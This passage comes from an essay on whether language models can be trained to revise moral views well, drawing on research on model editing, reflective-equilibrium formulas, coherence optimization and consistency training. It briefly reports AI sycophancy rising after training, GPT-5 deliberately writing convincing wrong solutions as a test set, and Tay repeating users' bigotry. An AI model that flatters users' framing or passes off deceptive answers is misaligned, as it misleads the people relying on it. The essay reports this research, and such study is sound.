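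The choices carried over to new dilemmas, but the method involves no judgment about which theory is better. It pushed one copy towards killing the wounded soldier and another towards sparing him, and both outcomes counted as successes. Neither copy had to consider whether a case like the soldier's is a reason to doubt its theory.

### What happens when someone edits a single judgment?

Model editing changes a model's judgment directly, without teaching it any reasoning. *CounterMoral* contains more than 1,200 such edits, mostly tested on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. One edit replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam illustrates. The benchmark then tests whether the model still gives the new judgment when the action or the verb is worded differently. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the new judgment.

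| Method | How it works | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| IKE | Puts examples of the edit in the prompt | 100% | 81% | 57% |
| SERAC | Sends matching questions to a second model | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| ROME | Rewrites one association in one layer | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| Basic fine-tuning | Retrains one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |

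ROME's results show that an edit can be tied to particular wording. The edited model gives the new judgment about "cheating on an exam" every time, but usually not when the prompt describes the same act in other words.

*CounterMoral* also tests similar but distinct cases, and the edits hardly affected them. This counts as a success on the benchmark, since an edit is supposed to change nothing else, but it could be a failure in a moral revision. Someone who had a good reason to see cheating in exams as creative would have to ask whether the reason also applies to cheating at cards. When Ana changed her mind about factory-farmed meat, she would have had to think about factory-farmed eggs too. An edit comes without a reason, so nothing determines which other judgments ought to change with it.

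### Does the stated reasoning lead to the verdict?

Training on worked examples is most useful if a model's reasoning affects what it concludes. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this with requests for advice from a set of 4,941 scenarios. For each scenario, a model first indicated which of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice directly and, separately, after reasoning in four steps. Another model identified the values in each piece of advice.

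The researchers scored how well the advice matched the model's stated values. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match between values and actions slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini, the newest of the four. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning, then left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the model's actions into line with its values.

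They also tried to repair the mismatch in GPT-4o. Having other models correct the final advice raised the score from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. Correcting the reasoning and then generating new advice from it raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same tool guided the corrections and measured the final scores, which may exaggerate the gains, but human judges also preferred the corrected advice. If better reasoning has so little effect on the advice, training a model to write better reasoning may not improve its verdicts much.

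The results also have a more charitable interpretation. A person who considers ambition and then decides that it shouldn't influence their advice has deliberated properly. Someone whose reasoning leads them away from their initial values may have improved those values. Because every departure from the first answer counts as a failure, the score can't distinguish pseudo-deliberation from a change of mind.

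Revising well also requires understanding the argument that prompts the revision. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles. One argument concerns a machine that would give you a life of pure pleasure cut off from reality. It holds that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, but refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure and pain aren't the only things that matter. Models received either the premises or the conclusion and had to supply the other.

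Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing claims and extra ones. Much of the shortfall came from the format. For example, a model that split "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims could get no credit for either. When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models improved by similar amounts. With the instructions that worked best for each, five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall.

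Without scores from human experts, we don't know how good that result is. Removing the source text barely reduced the models' performance and often improved it, which suggests that they had already learned these well-known arguments. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a model could follow an argument nobody had made before, and it doesn't measure whether the argument is any good.

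### Knowing when a principle should give way

Worked examples could teach a model to write in the style of someone revising their views, to apply a principle, or to recognise when a principle should give way. These abilities are easy to confuse. Suppose a clinic tells a model to keep what patients say confidential. One patient admits to an affair, and another says he is going to poison his brother.

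A model that had learned only the style would criticise and rewrite its drafts in both cases, whether or not they needed it. A model that could apply the principle would keep both secrets. A model that could also recognise when the principle should give way would keep the first secret but not the second, and could explain why. It would then add an exception to the principle for threats to life and apply that exception to other patients.

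The experiments give fairly strong evidence that models can learn to apply principles to new cases. The evidence comes from unfamiliar principles in Reflect-Reasoning and unfamiliar dilemmas in *MoralReason*. Both probably also taught some style, Reflect-Reasoning through frequent revision and *MoralReason* through rewards for keywords. Nobody has cleanly separated learning the style from learning to apply the principles.

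These results provide no evidence that this training teaches a model when a principle should give way. None of the training examples revises a principle, and none of the tests rewards doing so. If a Reflect-Reasoning model warned the brother, a judge scoring it on confidentiality would probably mark it down.

Models may have this ability anyway. Most of the models tested were small, and the largest current models were trained on many arguments about exceptions to moral rules. They would surely answer that the clinic's rule shouldn't protect a poisoner. But this exception is so familiar that a model could repeat it without being able to find a new one.

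Examples that teach this ability could come in pairs, like the two patients. Each pair would involve the same principle and one important difference, with an explanation of why the principle holds in one case and not the other. The best human philosophy contains many such pairs, and Carlsmith has proposed training on work of that kind. Where philosophers disagree about an exception, though, whoever prepares the examples would have to decide who is right.

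## Does making a model's views coherent make its moral judgments better?

A model could look for conflicts among its own moral judgments and remove them, instead of learning from worked examples prepared by people. This is attractive because so few complete revision records exist, but it helps only if more coherent moral views tend to be better.

"Coherent" has several meanings here. Views are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Reflective equilibrium also requires some of the views to support or explain others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Machine learning researchers sometimes measure joint predictability, which is how well a model can guess each answer from the others. The same set of views can be coherent in one of these senses but not in another.

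### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Critics have long complained that philosophers describe reflective equilibrium too vaguely, in terms such as "fit" and "balance", to guide anyone. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a version that a computer can run.

It starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's position consists of her commitments and her theory. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts, which may conflict indirectly but never include both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything those principles imply, including the principles themselves.

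Beisbart and colleagues score a position on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to the ones she started with:

account = 1 − (*a*/*N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*c*)²

faithfulness = 1 − (*f*/*N*)²

*N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. The mismatch *a* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. The theory has *k* principles, which imply *c* sentences. Finally, *f* is the number of starting commitments that she has dropped or reversed. For their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues combined the three as follows:

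score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The procedure alternates between picking the theory that scores best given the current commitments and picking the commitments that score best given the current theory. It stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the procedure always stops.

### Three sentences worked through

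Ana's change of mind about meat is small enough to calculate by hand. It involves three sentences:

- P: It is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for nothing more than someone's pleasure.
- D: Hurting dogs for pleasure is wrong.
- M: Buying factory-farmed meat is wrong.

P implies D. If Norcross is right that the two cases are alike, P also implies M. At first, Ana accepts P and D but rejects M.

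In the first step, the best theory is P by itself. It implies D, which she accepts, and M, which she rejects, so there is one mismatch and account is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so the score is 0.35 × 0.889 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.961. In the second step, the best change is to accept M, which raises account to 1, lowers faithfulness to 0.889, and raises the score to 0.989. No further change would raise the score, so the procedure stops.

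The table compares this with her other options, giving each the theory that suits it best.

| Ana's response | Views afterward | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | P, D, not M | 0.889 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 |
| Condemns buying the meat | P, D, M | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.989 |
| Gives up the principle | not P, D, not M | 0.889 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.950 |
| Gives up the principle and excuses Fred | not P, not D, not M | 0.889 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.917 |

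The formula selects the change that Ana made because that change lets one principle cover everything she believes and reverses only one of her views.

But the result depends on the weights. Her score drops by a ninth of the weight on account if she keeps the contradiction, and by a ninth of the weight on faithfulness if she removes it. If faithfulness had the larger weight, the self-contradictory position would score best. Beisbart and colleagues chose their weights for illustration, and they leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the person should determine them.

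The formula also doesn't take into account what the sentences mean. Suppose Tom believes that human pleasure justifies any amount of animal suffering. He sees that this implies it is acceptable to buy factory-farmed meat, which he agrees with, and to hurt dogs for fun, which he rejects. His three sentences have the same structure as Ana's, so all the numbers are the same. Under the procedure, Tom should accept hurting dogs for fun, which raises his score from 0.961 to 0.989. His case illustrates a common objection from philosophers, that bad views can fit together as well as good ones.

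Before Ana read Norcross, her position had no link from P to M, and her three views were consistent. Oddly, the best-scoring position still drops her opinion about meat and takes no view on it, because none of her principles implies that opinion. In a case this small, the heavy weight on systematicity makes her give up a view without any argument against it.

### How the formula behaves on larger cases

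Beisbart and colleagues mostly used a network of seven sentences. From 500 random starting points, the procedure reached the best possible score 95% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the theory and the commitments matched exactly. One set of starting views led to two outcomes with equally good scores, and the procedure chose between them at random.

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested four versions of the procedure on lists of 12 to 18 sentences. According to its *Summary*, inconsistent views usually became consistent, at least when account had more weight than faithfulness. Exact matches between theory and commitments were fairly rare, and the results depended heavily on the weights and the starting views. The report also identifies a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives full marks to any theory with a single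 principle, however little it explains. If Ana's theory were only "Hurting dogs for pleasure is wrong", it would score as high on systematicity as P.

People who start with different views don't generally end up with the same ones. Freivogel (2023) found that simulated people came to agree more but still reached different equilibria. In a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even when every member was guaranteed to reach one. An AI model that started from the opinions in its training data would therefore probably end up with views that depended on those opinions.

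### Revision records without people

Every run of the procedure produces a record of the initial views, each step, and the final views. The project's website, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a version written in Python, so anyone with a computer could generate these records in bulk. A simulated person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 starting positions, and 18 allow about 387 million. A developer could produce as many records as needed by also changing the implications and the weights. No one seems to have trained a language model on these records yet.

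These synthetic records would fill most of the five fields easily. The views before and after are exact. A developer could represent a new argument by adding an implication partway through, such as the link from P to M that Norcross gave Ana. The reason for each change is the improvement in the score. Later endorsement would be automatic and therefore worthless, because the procedure stops only when no further change would improve the score.

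Such records might teach a model to carry a change through to other judgments, which the edits in *CounterMoral* did not do. Developers could train a model to do this on millions of invented networks.

However, someone has to write the sentences and decide what implies what before the simulation starts, and people in real moral disputes often disagree about what implies what. Most replies to Norcross, for example, deny that P implies M. A language model could fill in the sentences and implications, but its existing moral views would then determine which arguments all the simulated people counted as valid.

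The number of sentences is also a problem. A philosopher's reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25, and with that many, the original procedure would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every step. Versions that change one sentence at a time are much faster, but they can miss a good revision that requires several changes at once.

### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

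Language models often contradict themselves, as Delphi did about genocide and drum practice. A model could become inconsistent even if everyone who wrote its training texts was perfectly consistent, so these contradictions don't have to come from careless reasoning in the texts.

Suppose three people write about meat:

| Author | Is it wrong to cause severe suffering for mere pleasure? | Does buying factory-farmed meat do that? | Is buying it wrong? |
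|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author's answers are consistent, since the second thinks the industry treats animals well enough and the third doesn't think animal suffering matters much. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. A model that learned how often people assert each sentence would assign 67% probability to each premise and 33% to the conclusion.

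Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether language models form their views this way. Their experiment did not involve ethics. They invented a tiny language in which every sentence states the order of two items, much like saying which of two people is taller. They then simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the 200 items and wrote texts that followed from it, and each society produced 101,000 texts. Betz and Richardson trained a new language model on each society's texts. To measure its confidence in a sentence, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" and checked which the model predicted.

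When most authors had expressed a view on a sentence, the model's confidence was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. The models also had the expected contradictions, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The least consistent of the models broke about one in five of the logical constraints tested. Models tended to be more inconsistent when the majority opinions in their society were more inconsistent (correlation 0.54).

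Betz and Richardson then had the models train themselves, in a process inspired by reflective equilibrium:

1. The model receives sentences in which it is already confident.
2. It continues each one into a short text, as the authors did.
3. A filter keeps the texts that the model rates as most probable.
4. The model trains on those texts, and the cycle repeats 600 times.

In one group of societies, the share of broken constraints fell from about 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from training on the models' own writing. The authors' texts had taught the models to draw conclusions as well as state opinions. When a model wrote down two of its views and continued in the same style, it sometimes wrote a consequence to which it had assigned a low probability. Training on that text then raised the probability.

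This resembles what happened to Ana, and the models' training included no examples of revisions. But the rankings had no correct answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether the models' views became more accurate as they became more consistent. In the example about meat, a model could remove the conflict by condemning the purchase, deciding that animals are well treated, or deciding that their suffering doesn't matter. Self-training would favour whichever of these the model's own texts happened to support. It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary language, where it is harder to tell which claims follow from others.

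### Choosing answers that predict each other

Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on *ProgressGym*, and colleagues propose a more ambitious theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026). They try to explain why language models can sometimes become more accurate without being told the right answers. They propose that several methods for achieving this, including having two copies of a model debate each other, work by finding answers that are jointly predictable.

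They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. In their example, 35% of people put mustard on a burger and 30% put mayonnaise on it, while 35% dip their fries in ketchup and 30% in mayonnaise. Mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise when the two foods are considered separately. But everyone who likes mayonnaise uses it for both, so mayonnaise with mayonnaise has a probability of 30%, while mustard with ketchup has only 17.5%. The mayonnaise pair is therefore more coherent, at log₂ 0.30 = −1.74 compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51.

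With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The model starts with some answer to every question. The algorithm picks a question at random, discards its answer, and has the model answer it again with all the other questions and answers in view. After many rounds, the answers tend to settle into sets in which each answer is easy to predict from the rest.

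The method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems that were not part of the process. In another experiment, a very small model evaluated solutions to harder problems, including some solutions that GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The model rated these deceptive solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it evaluated each separately, but they could be detected because they fitted less well with solutions to related problems.

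Mathematics suits the method because a false step conflicts with many related truths, and most texts state those truths correctly. The proofs by Qiu and colleagues depend on something similar. They call the model that supplies the probabilities the prior, and in practice it is usually a pretrained language model. Suppose developers have *N* correct answers to check against, and choose the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those *N* with coherence. Then, with probability 1 − *δ*, the overall accuracy of the chosen set is at least

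1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/*δ*))/*N*], where *G* = −2*χ* + log₂ *e*

Here *χ* (chi) is the coherence of the fully correct set of answers, according to the prior. With 1,000 known answers and *δ* = 0.05, the method guarantees an accuracy of at least 54% if *χ* is −50. If the correct answers are less coherent under the prior and *χ* is −200, the guarantee falls to 10%. The main theorem generalises this result, and its guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to whatever process generates the correct answers.

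Qiu and colleagues' theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, so another method might still do better in typical ones. The correct answers must, as a set, be more coherent under the prior than an average set of the model's answers, though they needn't be the most popular answers to each question. If they aren't more coherent, the process may settle on answers that fit together but are false.

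### What the prior contains when the questions are moral

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues didn't include moral questions, so what follows is an inference from their theory. A pretrained model learns its prior probabilities from what people have written. Human writing is a good guide to the correct answers in arithmetic, but on moral questions it is a record of existing opinion. If that opinion contains serious mistakes, the model's prior contains them too.

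Joint predictability can even favour an inconsistency. If 60 out of 100 people condemn hurting dogs for pleasure but see nothing wrong with factory-farmed meat, 25 condemn both, and 15 condemn neither, the most probable pair of answers is the one Norcross attacks. Its coherence is log₂ 0.60 = −0.74, compared with log₂ 0.25 = −2 for condemning both. An algorithm searching for the most predictable answers would keep the combination that Ana gave up.

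Adding questions about P and about the arguments for and against treating the two cases alike might help. The popular pair of views might then become harder to predict, because people who spell out that reasoning are less likely to hold both. Qiu and colleagues expect models that reason better to notice more such conflicts. They say that people almost always expose mistaken ideologies by finding an inconsistency, such as the conflict between the defence of slavery and universal human rights.

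People's moral views have also become worse by becoming more coherent. Earlier slaveholders had called slavery an evil while still holding slaves. Calhoun removed this conflict by calling slavery a good.

Coherence can also increase for reasons unrelated to truth. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They picked this case because it shows the effect clearly, and two other tests gave less consistent results. Still, if a model's moral advice became more uniform in this way, people might mistake its consistent tone for a settled moral outlook.

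### A model that became more decisive

The most direct evidence on moral judgment comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by three Google DeepMind researchers. They hoped that rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgments, and they measured consistency separately from other signs of quality.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logic. A program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This ruled out easy compromises, but the check couldn't be used to tell which duty mattered more.

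The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. For each dilemma, they had it write eight answers arguing from one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then judged which answer in each of the 28 possible pairs was better argued. It judged each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made answers like the winners more likely.

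The judge was reasonable to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it preferred the same argument whichever came first about two-thirds of the time. In those cases it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when the raters had a strong preference.

The researchers tested the model before and after training on three existing benchmarks. In the first, the model gives verdicts on moral dilemmas, and the order of the options is swapped. The second uses 1,391 requests for advice about personal disputes, with versions told from each side, to test whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story. In the third, the model chooses the moral of a fable from five options. The table also includes results for the original model with four well-chosen examples in its prompt and no extra training.

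| Measure | Before training | After training | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not comparable |

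Training halved the reversals and made the advice much more direct. Sycophancy hardly changed, but the model accepted the user's framing more often and became less accurate on fables. The model scored its own answers for framing and hedging. When a larger model rescored the answers, the rate of accepting the user's framing was much higher, but it still rose with training, from 54.3% to 58.6%.

The model had learned a style in which it used "must" and "should" more often, used "because" less often, and made fewer concessions to the other side. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict bases it on the easiest available premise, which is usually the one the user has just supplied. This is plausible and fits the last column, where the examples produced the steadiest verdicts but also a large rise in acceptance of the user's framing. The examples did reduce sycophancy,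 so consistency and sycophancy don't have to rise together either.

Even the gain in consistency was narrow. The trained model gave steadier verdicts on dilemmas but became less consistent at comparing arguments, which is the skill the training relied on. When it judged human-written arguments, its preference changed with the order in which they were presented in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

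### What can one small model show?

Gemma-4 4B is far smaller than the leading models, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once, so their error margins cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. They also tried two variations, one with artificial dilemmas instead of the novels and one that also trained the model's preliminary reasoning. Both kept nearly all the gain in consistency and were more sycophantic than the main version, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. The pattern is therefore probably not an accident of a single run, but a larger model might behave differently.

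One small model is enough to show that consistency can improve without better moral judgment. This matters because researchers often treat stable verdicts as a sign that a model has real moral views. But this result doesn't show that consistency never improves alongside moral judgment, or that training for consistency generally makes judgment worse.

The measures of judgment are also imperfect. Each fable has a single official moral, though a thoughtful reader might prefer another. Accepting a user's framing counts as a mistake even when the framing is fair. The sycophancy measure is the most convincing of the three, because a model that sides with both parties to the same dispute can't have judged the dispute on its merits.

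The experiment is also weaker evidence against coherence than its title suggests. The training rewarded persuasive and well-reasoned arguments about one dilemma at a time, and steadier verdicts were a side effect. Giving the same answer when the options are swapped is a very weak form of consistency. No part of the training compared the model's verdict on Jean Valjean's theft with its verdict on a similar theft in another novel, as reflective equilibrium would require. A method that did so might improve moral judgment more, but nobody has tested this on moral questions with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on consistency.

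### Which of two conflicting views should go?

Consistency still seems worthwhile. Two contradictory judgments can't both be right, so a model that gives both is wrong about at least one. Finding a contradiction therefore helps locate a mistake. A model can find contradictions without help from people, which is useful because there is no authoritative set of moral answers to check against.

But finding a contradiction is much easier than resolving it well. Suppose P, D and M are all true, so Ana starts with two true views and a false one. She can become consistent by condemning factory farming, which leaves her with three true views, or by abandoning the principle and excusing Fred, which leaves her with three false ones. Someone who removes a contradiction without knowing which view is mistaken can easily end up further from the truth.

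It can also be reasonable to live with a contradiction for a while. The philosopher who can't find a flaw in the argument for an enormous population, but can't accept its conclusion, would gain little by choosing between them today. She does better to become less confident in both the argument and her rejection of its conclusion, and keep thinking. A model trained to remove every conflict immediately couldn't do this, so training should reward it for noticing the conflict and saying that it is unsure.

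Choosing well between conflicting views takes information that fit doesn't provide, such as how much each view deserves to be trusted. Beisbart and colleagues treat all starting commitments as equal, but they note that the formula could give some more weight. Suppose Tom's judgment that hurting dogs for fun is wrong counts three times as much as each of his other views. If we replace *N* with the total weight, 5, and count mismatches by weight, accepting cruelty to dogs scores 0.964. Giving up his principle and suspending judgment about meat scores 0.984, so Tom now keeps his judgment about dogs.

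The formula doesn't determine the weight of 3. Someone has to decide that revulsion at cruelty is better evidence than an abstract claim about human pleasure, and another person might choose the opposite weights. Simulated records could give a model plenty of practice at working out how a change in one view affects its others, but the weights in those records are assumed. Records of people changing their minds and giving their reasons contain at least some evidence of which views those people trusted enough to keep.

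## Can examples of how people revised show how they ought to revise?

Knowing which views people trusted enough to keep is different from knowing which views they should have kept. A sceptic can build this difference into an argument that revision learning is impossible in principle, however many records researchers collect:

1. Training fits a model to the patterns in its records.
2. The records mix good changes of view with bad ones.
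3. Telling the good from the bad requires a standard that the records don't contain.
4. So the model learns how people change their views, not how they should.

The argument resembles David Hume's observation that statements about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be.

### How good is the sceptic's argument?

The first premise is true, but a model can still turn out better than its data. Suppose a thousand people add up the same columns of figures, and each gets a tenth of the totals wrong. Their mistakes are scattered over many wrong totals, so the most common answer for each column is the right one. A model that learns to give that answer will add better than any of the people it learned from. The same could happen with moral views when the mistakes are random, as when someone clicks the wrong button. But it fails when most people make the same mistake, and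 moral mistakes are often shared, as they were among slaveholders.

The second premise is hard to deny. When people judged the same dilemmas a week apart, most reversals came from people who reported no reasoned change of mind. The order of the cases affected the judgments of even professional philosophers.

The third premise is partly false. Records that include people's reasons also include standards for judging them, because people comment on their own changes and on each other's. They say "I was tired and wanted to go home", or "I had the facts wrong", or "he only said it to please her". A model trained on enough of these remarks would learn which kinds of change people approve of. But people's standards conflict too. One person gives up a view because a priest condemned it and thinks this is an excellent reason, while her brother thinks it is no reason at all. To side with either of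 them, the model would need a standard for judging standards, and the sceptic can repeat the premise about that standard.

However, the sceptic's premise would also apply to people. Children learn how to change their minds from examples and correction, and nobody gives them a standard from outside human practice. If the sceptic's argument were sound as it stands, no person could have learned how to revise a moral view either. The sceptic must accept this conclusion or explain what people bring to the examples that a model lacks.

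A comparison between AI and people is central to *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog published by the research organisation Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophical insight. Yet people know things that no observation could confirm, for example that a star still exists after it has receded beyond the visible universe. Whatever made such knowledge possible in humans could presumably work in a machine.

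One of Forethought's readers objected that we know about the star because of physics, which people built from observation, and that moral progress also comes from contact with the world. If so, a model may need new evidence about how people and animals live, and more records of old arguments won't replace it.

People may also bring feeling to the examples. Someone who has been in pain has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't come from anyone's testimony. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models absorb human intuitions from human text, and that current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless agony is bad. This is a fair reply about familiar cases, but it is less clear that intuitions absorbed from text would help with a new kind of creature whose suffering nobody has written about.

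### Five records and three rules

Even if every record described a good revision, a model could learn the wrong lesson from them. Here are five invented records.

| Person | View given up | Who persuaded them |
|---|---|---|
| A carter | Whipping a tired horse is fine | A vet |
| A father | Caning is good for children | A headteacher |
| A mill owner | Nine-year-olds may work at night | A doctor |
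| An asylum keeper | Patients may be kept in chains | A professor of medicine |
| A gambler | Dogfights are harmless fun | A judge |

In each case the practice caused suffering, the person who objected to it had more education, and the next generation condemned it. Three rules therefore predict all five changes:

- Extend concern to whatever suffers.
- Adopt what the next generation will say.
- Adopt the view of the more educated party.

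In the sixth case, a salmon farmer sees nothing wrong with crowding fish into pens or killing them without stunning them first. Suppose both practices make the fish suffer. A marine biologist tells him that the crowding is acceptable but the killing is wrong. The next generation, which will grow up on cheap salmon, will accept both.

| Rule | Crowded pens | Killing without stunning |
|---|---|---|
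| Extend concern to whatever suffers | Wrong | Wrong |
| Adopt what the next generation will say | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Adopt the view of the more educated party | Acceptable | Wrong |

Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data don't determine which of the several rules that fit them is right. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a machine may learn the wrong rules from labelled examples or fail to extrapolate beyond them. A test on more records like the first five would not reveal the problem, since all three rules would give the correct answers.

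More data would help if it included cases in which the rules disagree. The merchant who became an abolitionist after hearing a woman describe the sale of her children probably had more schooling than she did, so his record counts against the rule of siding with the better educated. But real collections also contain people who followed educated opinion into error, as many did when eugenics was respectable. Suppose that the rules disagree in 100 records, and that people sided with the better educated in 50, with whoever was suffering in 30, and with the view that was about to become popular in 20. With 100,000 such records, we could measure those proportions very precisely, but we still wouldn't know which group to imitate.

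Reasons help more than numbers do. If the carter says "I saw that the horse was in pain", his record supports the first rule, and if he says "the vet knows best", it supports the third. But reasons can mislead, as when people invent them afterwards, and they leave some questions open. The carter's remark about the horse, for example, doesn't show whether he cares about pain in general or only about pain in mammals.

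A preference for simple rules would be of limited help in choosing among the three, since all are about equally short in English. How simple a rule is for a neural network also depends on what the network has already learned. Education may be easier for it to detect than suffering, because educated people write differently. If so, the third rule would be the easiest to learn.

The sciences face underdetermination too, but a physicist with three theories can run an experiment for which they predict different results. Here, the sixth result is another moral judgment. We can sometimes make that judgment confidently, and a developer who suspects a particular bad rule can add records that count against it, but not if nobody has thought of the rule. Jiang and colleagues say that learning from examples can work when the set is large enough and carefully curated. The salmon case suggests that curation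 matters more than size, and curators need some idea of which changes were good.

### Right only by luck

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016, and within a day it was repeating their bigotry. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that every system that learns its norms purely from data has this weakness. Any true moral beliefs it holds are a matter of what philosophers call epistemic luck. It holds them only if it happened to get good data, and it would have learned the opposite just as readily from data that supported it.

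Olson thinks luck matters for morality but not for convention. Whether to wear a suit to a meeting depends on what other people expect, so a learner should follow the data, but whether to hit someone with a bat doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. Psychologists test whether children understand this difference by asking them whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it or if it happened somewhere else.

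Olson proposes a version of this test for machines. Researchers would train a system on correct judgments and then on the reverse of those judgments, such as "you should hit others with a bat". The system should change its views about clothes but not about hitting people with bats. Olson argues that to pass, a system needs some moral first principles that training can't overwrite.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) then built a learner with fixed moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning about what is forbidden or allowed. They report that it could still judge moral situations correctly and learn conventions when the training data was adversarial.

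This shows that the two kinds of learning can coexist in one system, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of luck, because the system now depends on whoever chose the prohibitions. Olson raises this objection himself, comparing the people who encode the prohibitions to a God whose commands the system accepts on authority. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That is plausible for a ban on harming people, but a slaveholder could have accepted the ban while denying that it covered slaves, and a system built to resist contrary data might have resisted the abolitionists' arguments.

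People depend on luck too. Someone raised among enthusiastic slaveholders would probably have approved of slavery, but we don't usually conclude from this that nobody today knows slavery is wrong. A fairer demand is that a learner withstand a reasonable amount of bad data. A model that compares each new record with everything else it has learned might reject a few hundred records praising cruelty, but it could hardly reject them if it had seen nothing else.

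### Letting good judges label the records

If the records don't contain the right standard, developers can add one by having good judges separate good revisions from drift. Even imperfect judges help. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records are good revisions and 400 are drift, and a judge classifies 80% of each kind correctly. Keeping only the records she approves leaves 480 good revisions and 80 cases of drift, which raises the share of good revisions from 60% to 86%. If a second judge is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, keeping only the records both approve leaves 384 good revisions and 16 cases of drift, which raises the share to 96%.

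If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 86%. The 80 bad records may also resemble each other, because the judges accepted them all out of the same prejudice, and a model could learn that prejudice as a rule.

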